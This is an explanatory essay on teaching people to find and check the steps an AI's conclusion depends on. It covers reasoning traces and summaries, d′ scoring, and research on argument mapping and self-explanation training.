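# Teaching people to find and check the steps on which an AI's conclusion depends

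## What it means for an AI's conclusion to depend on a step

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually give reasons along with their answers. A reader deciding whether to accept an answer seldom has time to check every reason, and seldom needs to, because the answer usually depends on only a few of them. Whether people can learn to find and check those few is partly an old question about critical reading and partly a new one about how AI systems produce text.

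Suppose someone asks whether a bookshelf with a limit of 40 kg will hold a 30-volume encyclopaedia, and an AI system replies:

1. This edition came out in 1998.
2. Each volume weighs 1.2 kg.
3. The set therefore weighs 36 kg, so the shelf will hold it.

If the edition came out in 1994, the first line is false, but the answer doesn't change because the publication year doesn't affect the books' weight. The answer is wrong, however, if each volume weighs 1.5 kg, because the set then weighs 45 kg.

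A *step* is one statement in a chain of reasoning, whether a premise, a calculation or an inference. (The third line above contains two steps, a multiplication and an inference from the weight to whether the shelf will hold.) A *load-bearing step* is one whose falsity would overturn the conclusion or leave it unsupported. Conclusions are commonly left unsupported when the reader learns that a step is wrong but not what the right answer is. If the reader learns that 1.2 kg is wrong but not the true weight, the shelf may still hold, but the reader no longer has a reason to think so.

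How false a step is can matter as much as whether it is false. At 1.3 kg a volume, the set weighs 39 kg and the shelf holds. The conclusion requires only that a volume weigh no more than about 1.33 kg, which is easier to check than the exact weight. It also matters what else supports the conclusion. If the reply had added that the shelf's maker tested it with this set, either reason would have been enough, so the conclusion would not have depended on either one alone.

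The conclusion also depends on claims that appear nowhere in the reply. An *unstated premise* is a claim that the argument needs but leaves out, and one such premise here is that the shelf is otherwise empty. If 10 kg of atlases were already on it, the shelf would carry 46 kg even if every line of the reply were true. Checking the written lines more closely would not reveal the extra weight.

### Logical and causal dependence

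The shelf example shows *logical dependence*, because the conclusion isn't justified without the weight of a volume, whoever or whatever wrote the answer. An answer has a *causal dependence* on a step if the model would have written something else without that step. A reader with enough knowledge can work out logical dependence from the text alone, but establishing causal dependence takes an experiment on the model.

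Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested for causal dependence by deleting one sentence from a model's reasoning, keeping the others, and having the model generate a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the original had depended causally on the deleted one. In one case, the model had to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Its reasoning included the remark "let me break this down step by step". In a later sentence, the model had noted that each sprint is 60 metres, but when the remark was deleted, it began to consider what to find first instead. Yet the remark contains no information about James, and the correct total of 540 metres can be calculated without it.

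The reverse happened in the same text. An early sentence restated the problem's figures, including the 60 metres that the later sentence about the length of a sprint plainly needs. Deleting the restatement did not change the later sentence's meaning, presumably because the figure was still in the question.

Levy and colleagues count every sentence as a step. Under the narrower definition above, "let me break this down" is not a step, because it is not a premise, a calculation or an inference, and a reader looking for the answer's logic would be right to skip it. This is one reason causal links are hard to see from outside. Readers in the study identified them 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

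The kind of dependence that matters varies with the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether to load the shelf needs only the logical kind. Someone auditing a lending system to find out whether an applicant's postcode affected the decision needs the causal kind, because even a flawless argument for the decision would not show whether the postcode affected it.

### What the reader gets to see

Many current systems are *reasoning models*, which write a working text before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares the kinds of text that may then reach a user. The *reasoning trace* is the working text, and a *reasoning summary* is a shortened account of it. An *after-the-fact explanation* gives reasons that a model generates once the answer is fixed.

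In the shelf example, a trace might contain a first guess of 1.5 kg, a doubt about it and a switch to 1.2 kg. A summary might reduce this to a statement that the model estimated the weight of the set. An after-the-fact explanation would give reasons why the shelf will hold, probably with no mention of the heavier figure. The conclusion depends on the weight estimate in all three cases, but a reader would find a hint that the estimate is shaky only in the trace.

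Most leading commercial developers do not provide the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers building on Claude, no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models send no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and gives a summary only to developers who opt in, according to the edition of its *Reasoning models* written for GPT-5.5. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models return only the final output by default, but developers can request "thought summaries", which Google defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

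The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the trace in a separate field beside the answer when its *Thinking Mode* is on, as it is by default. OpenAI also supports returning the trace for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone may download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks those who offer the models through one common type of interface to return the trace unless a request excludes it, a feature that OpenAI's own hosted models lack.

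All of this guidance is for developers, and what an ordinary user sees depends on what the app's developer passes on. The text users don't see can be most of what the model wrote. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) were reasoning, leaving about a seventh for the visible reply.

A summary fills this gap only partly. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no figure for how often they omit a step on which the conclusion depends. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, gives one reason for the answer, that it is a well-known fact, and is mostly about the tone of the reply. That is fine for such a simple question, but a similar summary for a question about drug dosage would give the reader very little to check.

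When no summary of the reasoning appears, the reader sees only the reasons given in the answer and can easily mistake them for the working that produced it. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the reasoning shows three divisions with remainders and the result, 21. Claude then begins its answer by saying that it will use the Euclidean algorithm, although it already has the result. In that sense the explanation comes after the fact, even if it repeats the earlier working line for line.

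This matters a great deal to a reader who takes the explanation as a record of what the model did, though not to one who only wants to know whether 21 is right, since anyone can redo the three divisions. Readers also can't reliably get the real record by asking for it. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

### Finding a step, judging it, and judging what follows

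Training can aim at three different skills: finding the step on which the conclusion depends, judging whether that step is true, and judging whether the conclusion follows from the steps. A person can easily have one of these skills without another. A reader with no scale and no copy of the encyclopaedia can see at once that the conclusion depends on the weight of a volume and still have no idea whether 1.2 kg is right. A librarian who remembers the edition may know that 1998 is the wrong year and reject the answer for that reason. She is right about the year, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, so she has rejected a sound conclusion.

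Another reader looks up the date, weighs a volume, redoes the multiplication, finds no errors and puts the set up next to the atlases. He has checked every line but missed an unstated premise that the conclusion needs.

Tests of readers often blur these skills. *Error detection* means judging that reasoning contains a mistake, and *error localisation* means naming the step that contains it. Suppose the volumes do weigh 1.5 kg and the date is also wrong. If the librarian objects only to the date, she would pass a detection test, but only a localisation test would show that she had missed the step on which the answer depends. A course that raises detection scores may therefore have taught people to find faults in general, which is less useful than finding the fault that affects the answer.

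### How researchers score success

A reader who rejects everything does well on a test that contains only flawed reasoning, so researchers mix in sound items and report two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed items that the reader flags as flawed, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reader wrongly flags.

To combine the two, psychologists use a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

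d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Readers who flag sound and flawed items equally often have a d′ of zero, no matter how many they flag.

The formula assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader, who flags every item above a personal threshold c. Suspicion follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound items and on d′ for flawed ones. The false alarm rate is the share of the sound-item curve above c, so z(false alarm rate) = −c. The hit rate is the share of the flawed-item curve above c, so z(hit rate) = d′ − c. Subtracting the first value from the second removes c and leaves d′, the distance between the curves, which measures how well the reader tells flawed items from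 sound ones, regardless of how readily the reader flags items in general.

A reader with 70% hits and 15% false alarms has z values of 0.52 and −1.04, so d′ is about 1.56. A second reader, with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, has z values of 0.84 and −0.52 and a d′ of about 1.37. The second reader catches more errors but discriminates worse. If the first reader lowered the threshold until the hit rate reached 80%, the false alarm rate under the model would be about 24%, below the second reader's 30%.

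The more suspicious reader may still be preferable when a missed error could kill someone. But when most answers are right, that reader raises many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a flaw, the less suspicious reader would catch 35 of them and wrongly reject about 143 good answers, while the more suspicious reader would catch 40 and wrongly reject 285. People who reject that many good answers will probably stop checking, or stop using the system.

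The distinction changes how we read published results. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, of which four were right and four wrong. One group also saw the full reasoning trace, and another saw arguments for and against each answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. We calculate from the published figures that readers of the trace caught about 45% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the right ones, while readers of the two-sided arguments caught about 53% and rejected 32%.

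That gives a d′ of roughly 0.58 for people who saw the trace and 0.54 for those who saw the two-sided arguments, against 0.19 for those who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. The case for this looks weak on d′, because 0.58 and 0.54 are too close to separate with about 25 people in each group. People who saw the two-sided arguments may have caught more wrong answers more because they were readier to reject answers than because they were better at telling right from wrong.

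A reader who sees only four flawed items in a short test can easily catch all of them. Because z(100%) is infinite, researchers either pool many readers' answers or adjust the extreme rates before they calculate.

Studies of teaching usually report an *effect size*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If trained readers average 65 points and untrained readers 60, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.5, and the average trained reader scores higher than about 69% of untrained readers.

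People disagree about how to help readers find and check the steps on which an AI's conclusion depends. Some would teach readers to map an argument, so that they can identify its unstated premises and the steps its conclusion depends on before they start checking. Others favour practice on flawed reasoning, with feedback on which mistakes the reader caught and missed. Lateral reading means leaving a text to see what other sources say about its claims and origin, and its advocates would have readers spend less time on the AI's argument itself. Others would change what readers are shown, because a better display may help people who will never take a course. Sceptics doubt that an AI's written reasoning explains how it reached its answer, and worry that lessons in reading it closely will teach people to trust it for the wrong reasons.

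## The case for teaching readers to map the argument

An *argument map* is a diagram of how the claims in an argument support one another. It usually has the conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and the reasons for those reasons further down. In the late 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne began building a critical thinking course around such maps. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder argues that people who draw many maps, with good feedback, become better at reasoning in general. If he is right, a student who has spent a term mapping philosophy papers should also be better at finding the steps on which an AI's answer about heating depends, though none of the studies below tested that.

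Advocates think this needs teaching because students don't pick it up on their own. Davies (2014), in *Computer-Aided Argument Mapping as a Tool for Teaching Critical Thinking*, cites a study of 76 students in which only 30% could identify and distinguish the claims and reasons in a text. Most of the students chose reasons that could not have supported the claim. Davies, who also worked at Melbourne and favours mapping, partly blames prose, because the surrounding words hide the argument.

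### Drawing the map

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, which uses electricity to move heat into the house from outside. The system replies as follows (all the figures are invented):

1. The house burns 12,000 kWh of gas a year at 6p per kWh, which costs £720.
2. The boiler is 90% efficient, so the house needs 10,800 kWh of heat.
3. Heat pumps first went on sale in 2010.
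4. This model has an efficiency of 4.0, meaning that it delivers 4 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity, so it will use 2,700 kWh.
5. At 25p per kWh the electricity will cost £675, so the heat pump will save money.

The reader starts by writing down the conclusion that the heat pump will save money. The wording matters because a claim that it will save £45 a year would depend on more of the figures than a claim that it will save something.

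The reader next lists the supporting claims and works out which of them depend on each other. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) describe a convention for this that they taught at Princeton, in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Claims belong to a single reason if each has to be plausible for the others to support the conclusion, and to separate reasons if each supports the conclusion independently. The prices and efficiencies in the reply belong to a single reason, because the price of electricity doesn't support the conclusion unless the reader also knows how much electricity the heat pump will use. If the reply had added that bills fell in the identical house next door after it got the same model, that would be a separate reason, because it would still support the conclusion if the efficiency of 4.0 turned out to be wrong.

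Charles Twardy, who took over the Melbourne course from van Gelder, found that confusing these two arrangements was students' most common mistake. Even very bright students made it surprisingly often, he writes in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004). Someone checking an answer who treats the prices and efficiencies as separate reasons will assume that the good figures make up for a bad one, when one bad figure is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported.

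### Supplying what the argument leaves out

Twardy's students used two rules devised by a colleague, Neil Thomason, to look for unstated premises. The Rabbit Rule requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear in each reason for it, since nobody can conclude anything about rabbits from premises that never mention them. The Holding Hands rule requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

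Both rules turn something up in the heat-pump reply. The conclusion is about saving money, but the reasons are only about the yearly cost of fuel, so the argument needs a premise that connects the two. And nothing else in the reply has anything to do with when heat pumps went on sale, which suggests that the remark does no work. (It is also false, as people were heating their homes with them decades before 2010.)

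The missing connection is what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a *warrant*. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he distinguishes two ways to challenge a claim. A challenger who asks "What have you got to go on?" wants facts, which Toulmin calls data. A challenger who asks "How do you get there?" already has the facts and wants to know why they support the claim. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. More facts about Harry would not answer the second question, because the same question would arise about each of them.

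A warrant covers every argument of the same type, so a reader can test it on other cases. The warrant in the heat-pump reply is roughly that a household saves money if it pays less each year for the same heat. A heater that costs £10,000 and cuts the bill by £1 a year is a counterexample. Toulmin allows for warrants that hold only "presumably", or only in the absence of special circumstances, and this one holds only if the purchase price is low enough.

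Theorists disagree about whether warrants differ from premises. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports that some find the distinction clear in Toulmin's own examples but say it breaks down in practice, while others would treat the warrant as one more premise that works together with the rest. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) defends the concept and argues that people who adopted Toulmin's scheme have often distorted it. The dispute makes little difference to someone checking an answer, because if the missing claim is false, the argument fails whether that claim is called a warrant or a premise.

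Readers can also expose warrants with a method from Habernal and colleagues, who asked people to take the reason in an argument and invent an assumption under which it would support the opposite claim. One argument was that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The same reason supports the opposite claim if most house cats don't face enemies, which shows that the original argument depends on the assumption that they do. Similarly, the figures in the heat-pump reply could support the claim that the heat pump will lose money, if it costs far more to buy than a boiler. The method doesn't always work, because some reasons are so tied to one side that no plausible assumption would make them support the other.

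Readers can also make the hidden premises they supply too strong. Twardy's students tended to choose premises stronger than the author could have meant, which made the arguments easy to attack. The heat-pump argument needs only the premise that any extra cost of buying the heat pump is smaller than what the household will save on fuel over the pump's lifetime, not the stronger premise that purchase price is irrelevant.

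A reader who applies the rules can also miss a word that changes its meaning. Twardy's favourite example, which satisfies both rules, is a proof that a crust of bread is better than a steak, because a crust is better than nothing and nothing is better than a steak. A more practical example would be an argument that takes an "efficiency" of 4.0, which the manufacturer measured on a mild day in a laboratory, and uses it to estimate a yearly bill that depends on the average efficiency over a whole winter.

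### Denying each step

In the *denial test*, the reader takes the completed map, supposes that each step in turn is false, and checks whether the conclusion still has support. The test relies on a rule that Twardy gives for evaluating maps: if one of several premises that work together fails, the whole reason they form no longer supports the conclusion. The conclusion is then unsupported unless there is a separate reason for it.

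The reader can simply suppose that the 2010 remark is false, and the conclusion doesn't change. With a number, as with the weight of the encyclopaedia volumes, the reader has to ask how wrong it would need to be to change the conclusion. At an efficiency of 3.0, the heat pump uses 3,600 kWh and costs £900 a year, so the conclusion reverses. One kWh of gas costs 6p and yields 0.9 kWh of heat. To supply that much heat, a heat pump of efficiency E uses 0.9/E kWh of electricity, which costs 22.5/E pence. This is less than 6p only if E is above the break-even point of 3.75.

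Changing one figure at a time, and keeping the others as the reply gives them, produces these limits:

| Figure | Value in the reply | The saving disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burned | 12,000 kWh | no value |
| Gas price | 6p | 5.625p or less |
| Boiler efficiency | 90% | 96% or more |
| Heat pump efficiency | 4.0 | 3.75 or less |
| Electricity price | 25p | about 26.7p or more |

The amount of gas a house burns doesn't change which system is cheaper. A house that burned twice as much would pay £1,440 for gas or £1,350 for electricity, so the heat pump would still save money. But the saving would be £90 a year, so the amount matters a great deal if the reply promises £45. Boiler efficiency could change which system is cheaper, but any value from 85% to 95% leaves the heat pump cheaper, at between £637.50 and £712.50 a year. The top of that range is close to the £720 that gas costs.

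The unstated premise about purchase price can weaken the conclusion more than any of these. If the heat pump cost £3,000 more than a new boiler (also an invented figure), a saving of £45 a year would take about 67 years to cover the difference.

Testing one step at a time can miss the combined effect of small errors. A heat pump with an efficiency of 3.9 would cost £692 a year to run, and a boiler efficiency of 95% would put the heat pump's cost at £712.50. Neither change alone reverses the conclusion, but together they bring the cost to about £731, which is more than the gas costs. When a conclusion holds by a narrow margin, the reader should also try several plausible errors at once.

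### Deciding what to check first

An error of only 6 or 7% in any figure in the table, except the amount of gas, could erase the saving. The figures differ in how likely such an error is. The household can read both prices off its bills. The boiler's efficiency is less certain, but it would have to be unusually high to matter. The heat pump's efficiency is a forecast for a machine not yet installed in this house, so it is worth checking first. The purchase price is also worth checking early, because it is missing from the reply and a quotation would settle it.

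Reason!Able, the software van Gelder developed for the course, gave students some help with judging how doubtful a claim was. When they reached a claim with no further reasons beneath it, they had to say what kind of grounds it rested on, such as common knowledge, eyewitness testimony or expert opinion. Each kind came with conditions. For example, an expert opinion counted only if the expert was sincere, had no conflict of interest and was speaking within their own field, and if other experts did not seriously dispute the point. An efficiency of 4.0 quoted by the company selling the heat pump would fail because the company has a conflict of interest.

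Twardy reckons that mapping a two-paragraph argument properly takes half an hour or more, and a passage of Hume that he already knew well took him over an hour. Few people will spend that long on an AI's answer about heating. So the case for teaching mapping rests on the hope that someone who has drawn many maps will notice a missing premise without drawing another. Van Gelder suggests that one way mapping might help is by building mental templates of how arguments fit together, but he says that researchers have done little to test why it helps.

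### Whether the courses work

Cullen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a course in argument mapping improves reasoning beyond its own exercises. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in classes of fifteen. Each week they mapped extracts from philosophy papers in groups of two or three, mapped more for homework, and revised their maps after feedback. The instructors rarely explained the readings. They wanted students to work at least ten hours a week, including class time.

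The seminar students took a Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start of the term and a different version at the end. So did 56 other Princeton first-years, most of whom had been interested in the seminar but couldn't get a place. On average, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison group 0.48 more. The test passages looked nothing like the seminar's texts, so the students had learned more than how to repeat their homework.

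Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.71. Judging by their figures, they divided the difference by the spread of the students' gains, which was narrower than the spread of their scores. Dividing by the spread of scores on the first test gives about 0.5. The seminar students had also started lower, at 15.9 correct answers against 17.4, and in both groups students with low first scores tended to gain more. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5 (confidence interval 0.67 to 2.34), or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. That is still a worthwhile gain from one term's course.

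The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that adjustment can't remove. The groups had similar admission test scores and planned to study similar subjects. But students had to apply to the programme that offered the seminar, and those who got in may have been readier to improve. The seminar students had also spent a term with the people giving the final test, and may have tried harder on it than the comparison students, who came in for $20 or as volunteers. Van Gelder warns that motivation can make a huge difference to scores on such tests.

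In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know the writers' identities also gave higher marks to essays by 15 seminar students than to essays on the same topics by 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. The effect size was 0.87, with a wide interval from 0.26 to 1.48. This comparison has the same problem of self-selection.

Twardy's evidence addresses a different worry, the *founder effect*, in which a method does well because its enthusiastic inventor is teaching it. He taught at Monash, a nearby university whose philosophers doubted the Melbourne results and agreed to compare the two courses' gains on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice exam. Melbourne's gains were much larger. Twardy suspected a founder effect because van Gelder had devised the approach, software and materials, and had been the course's only teacher since Melbourne adopted it. So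 Twardy, a novice lecturer, replaced him. The class of about 135 gained 0.72 standard deviations over the term, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder.

This makes it unlikely that van Gelder's lecturing explained most of the gain. But Twardy used van Gelder's materials, and van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups. Twardy also had no control group. He compared his class with published gains from other courses, and he acknowledges that their students and teachers differed in many ways.

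Van Gelder's own summary of the field has the same gap. He pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-term mapping course and found an average gain of about 0.7, rising to 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. He estimates that students gain about 0.11 in a term at university anyway, which leaves roughly 0.6 for the mapping course. Many of the studies were unpublished, and van Gelder had a professional stake in the answer. He acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial and that other kinds of teaching might work as well. A decade later, *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualisation, still said that the evidence needed consolidating.

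The largest meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching in general, published by Abrami and colleagues in 2015, found a smaller average effect than the mapping studies did. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a review of that meta-analysis by a group at the Technical University of Munich, gives the average as 0.30 across 341 results. Study design explains only some of the gap between this average and the mapping gains of 0.7 or more. In Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), studies that tested a single group before and after teaching averaged 0.39, while true experiments averaged 0.30.

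The choice of test may account for more of mapping's apparent advantage over other teaching. Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which students on mapping courses took both the California test and LSAT questions, and the effects were a third as large on the LSAT. They consider the California test unreliable, partly because its two versions share some questions. Twardy used it, as did van Gelder in his best-known studies. If the LSAT is the better measure, much of the advantage could disappear.

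### Whether the maps are what helps

Students in the Princeton seminar learned to map arguments, but they also had three instructors for each class of fifteen and received detailed written comments every week. The comparison group had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how much of the gain came from drawing the arguments rather than from intensive practice in analysing them.

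Abrami and colleagues found that courses combining realistic problems, discussion and mentoring had an average effect of 0.57, according to Clearing House Unterricht, though only 19 results fell into that group. The Princeton seminar combined all three, and its effect was no larger. Good teaching of this kind may therefore produce such a gain with or without diagrams.

Christopher Dwyer and colleagues tested argument mapping more directly in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011). They divided 81 psychology students into a group that learned to map arguments, a group that learned to summarise them in a hierarchical outline, and a control group. After eight weeks, both trained groups scored higher than the control group on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also scored higher than the control group on evaluation, and the outlining group did so on analysis.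 The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly.

That result casts some doubt on Twardy's guess that a traditional course with as much practice would not match the Melbourne gains, but it does not refute it. With about 27 students in a group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps. Still, a reader who makes an indented list of the reasons in an AI's answer may do about as well as one who draws boxes and arrows.

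Van Gelder would object that short trials don't test his method. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), he complained that outside researchers kept leaving out a crucial ingredient and then, predictably, usually failed to get his results. He considers extensive practice the most important ingredient. His complaint is partly fair, since his pooled studies show larger gains on more intensive courses. But across critical thinking teaching in general, Abrami and colleagues found similar effects for courses lasting an hour and courses lasting more than a semester. And if mapping works only with extensive practice and expert feedback, it will reach few of the people who use AI systems. Van Gelder himself says that instructors with strong mapping skills are scarce.

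### Whether trained people find missing premises

None of these courses reported a separate score for finding unstated premises, the part of the method that careful reading can least easily replace. Twardy's students knew the Rabbit Rule by heart, but for the first half of the term they usually left out the hidden premise that the argument most depended on. They easily spotted the same omission in someone else's map, so he thinks that with their own maps, their minds filled the gap before they could notice it.

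Habernal and colleagues measured something close to this skill. They gave 173 people recruited online a reason and a claim from the comments on a *New York Times* debate page, and asked which of two similar-looking statements was the missing warrant. In the example about declawing cats, the choice would be between "most house cats face enemies" and "most house cats don't face enemies". Each person answered ten questions. The average score was 79.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who reported extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. General education made almost no difference.

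Habernal and colleagues asked people how much training in argument they had already had, but did not train anyone themselves, so their results don't establish that training raises scores by about 11 points. People who are good at this sort of puzzle are probably more likely to take logic courses and to finish them. The questions also varied in difficulty, and the researchers could not control who got the harder ones. We would therefore expect a correlation between training and scores whether or not training worked.

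The task is also easier than the one facing a reader of an AI's answer. Someone choosing between two statements about cats and their enemies already knows that the argument assumes something about enemies, whereas someone reading the heat-pump reply has no such cue that it assumes something about the purchase price.

Habernal and colleagues also found that people who knew more about a topic did not do noticeably better, and suggested that the skill is probably independent of subject knowledge. This is the most hopeful finding for anyone who wants to teach it as a general skill. But the debates were about topics such as pets and voting, where nearly everyone has enough background to see what an argument assumes. A reader would not realise that a heat pump's efficiency might be a laboratory figure without already knowing that efficiency falls when it is cold outside.

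## The case for practising on flawed reasoning

Twardy's students often left the most important hidden premise out of their own argument maps, yet they easily spotted the same omission in someone else's. Advocates of practice on flawed reasoning would build a course on that ability by giving readers worked material with mistakes in it, asking them to find the mistakes, and telling them which ones they caught and missed. There is good evidence that readers need such practice and that short training changes how they read. It is much less clear that training makes them better at telling bad reasoning from good, because most of the trials included no sound reasoning that readers could have wrongly rejected.

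### Why readers miss mistakes

Psychologists call the ability to notice one's own failures to understand *comprehension monitoring*. Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, tested it by giving schoolchildren essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions. They could remember the relevant information when asked and could draw the necessary inferences, and they were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter.

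The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones. If a child reads that a shop opens every day and later that it is closed on Mondays, the contradiction is explicit. It is implicit if the child reads instead that the owner works alone and spends every Monday at a market in another town, because the child then has to work out that the shop can't be open on Mondays.

In later studies, Markman had children repeat the contradictory sentences, so that both were fresh in their minds, and warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store the statements, infer what follows from them, hold the results in mind and compare them. Children of about 8 to 12 could do all this but did not do so unprompted.

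Adults with far more training miss mistakes too. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reviews studies in which mathematics undergraduates could not reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Some failed to reject an argument that proved the converse of the theorem, which is like treating a proof that every square is a rectangle as a proof that every rectangle is a square. Students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted one after finding a flaw in it. Experience did not always help. In one study, first-year students became less willing over the year to accept a few examples as a proof, but more willing to accept any argument in general notation, valid or not.

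Hard work does not guarantee understanding. Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis (2015), in *How do undergraduates read mathematical texts*, tracked the eyes of 38 students as they read a textbook section on graph theory. Neither the time students spent reading nor their effort, judged by how long their eyes rested on each spot, predicted their scores on a test of the material.

Where readers look may matter more. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared beginning undergraduates with research mathematicians as they judged whether proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as algebra, and a smaller share on the surrounding words, which often state the logic. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often. Someone who read the heat-pump reply the way the students read proofs would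 redo the divisions and skip over the "so" before the claim that the heat pump will save money.

### How the exercises work

In *self-explanation*, the reader stops after each line and explains why it is true, using earlier lines or their own knowledge. If the line conflicts with what they thought they understood, they raise a question. Loughborough University, where Hodds and colleagues worked, offers a booklet that teaches the method in about 20 minutes.

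The training warns students against paraphrasing and monitoring, which are easier than self-explanation. One example is a proof that 3.14 is a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, because it equals 314/100. A student who remarks that both numbers have to be whole is only paraphrasing the definition, and one who says "OK, I understand" is only monitoring their own understanding. A student who self-explains would say that 314 and 100 work because they are whole numbers whose ratio is 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would have worked too. That student has also learned that the proof depends on the ratio, not the particular numbers.

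An *erroneous worked example* is a complete solution with a deliberate mistake. The student finds the line that doesn't follow, explains why it is wrong and why someone might believe it, corrects it, and carries the correction through to the end. Suppose the price of a £100 coat rises by 20%, then falls by 20%, and the solution gives the final price as £100. The mistake is to treat both changes as £20, when the fall is 20% of £120, or £24. Carrying the correction through changes the answer to £96. If the question had been whether the coat now costs less than £110, the answer would have been yes with or without the mistake.

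A list of error types gives readers questions to ask of any text of a certain kind. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* recommends the mnemonic RAMbo to inexperienced reviewers of medical trials. The R prompts them to ask whether the researchers assigned patients to groups at random, whether they concealed the assignments, and whether the groups were similar at the start. A list can help readers notice omissions, which are easy to miss in a text that reads smoothly, but readers may overlook any kind of error that is not on it.

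### What self-explanation training achieves

Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates either to complete about 20 minutes of self-explanation training or to read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. The students then read a proof, commented aloud on each line, and took a test with the proof still in front of them. Trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, an effect size of 0.95. Trained students also gave about twice as many explanations that used a definition or theorem that the text did not state. They had received no feedback on their practice explanations, so the gain did not depend on feedback.

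Some of the test questions were about logical dependence. The proof concerned "triadic" numbers, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and "monadic" numbers, which leave a remainder of 1. It showed that there are infinitely many triadic primes, as follows:

1. The product of any number of monadic numbers is monadic.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes. They can then be used to construct a triadic number, M, that none of them divides.
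3. M is odd, so all its prime factors are monadic.
4. M is therefore monadic, which contradicts the way it was constructed.

In one question, students had to identify which claims depend on the fact about products. The last line depends on it because it treats M as a product of monadic primes, but the claim that no triadic prime divides M doesn't. This task is close to finding the steps on which a conclusion depends, but Hodds and colleagues report only total scores, so the training may have helped more with other kinds of question.

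Their next experiment used eye tracking. Trained students' eyes rested longer on each spot and moved between lines more often than untrained students' eyes, even after adjusting for reading time. In that respect they read more like the mathematicians. The trained group again scored higher on the test (7.56 out of 10 against 5.56), though the experiment included only 28 students.

The effect was smaller in ordinary lectures, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on a booklet about either self-explanation or time management. The self-explanation group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a proof they read straight afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. These gains are about as large as the adjusted advantage from the Princeton mapping seminar, which lasted a term. But the Princeton students took a test unlike anything in their course, whereas these students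 were both trained and tested on proofs.

### Whether understanding helps readers catch errors

These experiments measured comprehension. None asked students to find a mistake, so there were no hits or false alarms to count. One proof in the appendix has "4a" where the algebra needs "4j". If the students saw that version, their scores don't show whether anyone noticed.

Better comprehension might help people detect errors. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to understand one proof and to judge whether another was valid, and found negligible differences in how they read for the two tasks. If people read in much the same way for both purposes, training that improves one may improve the other. But people can look at the same lines in the same order and still fail to ask whether a line is false.

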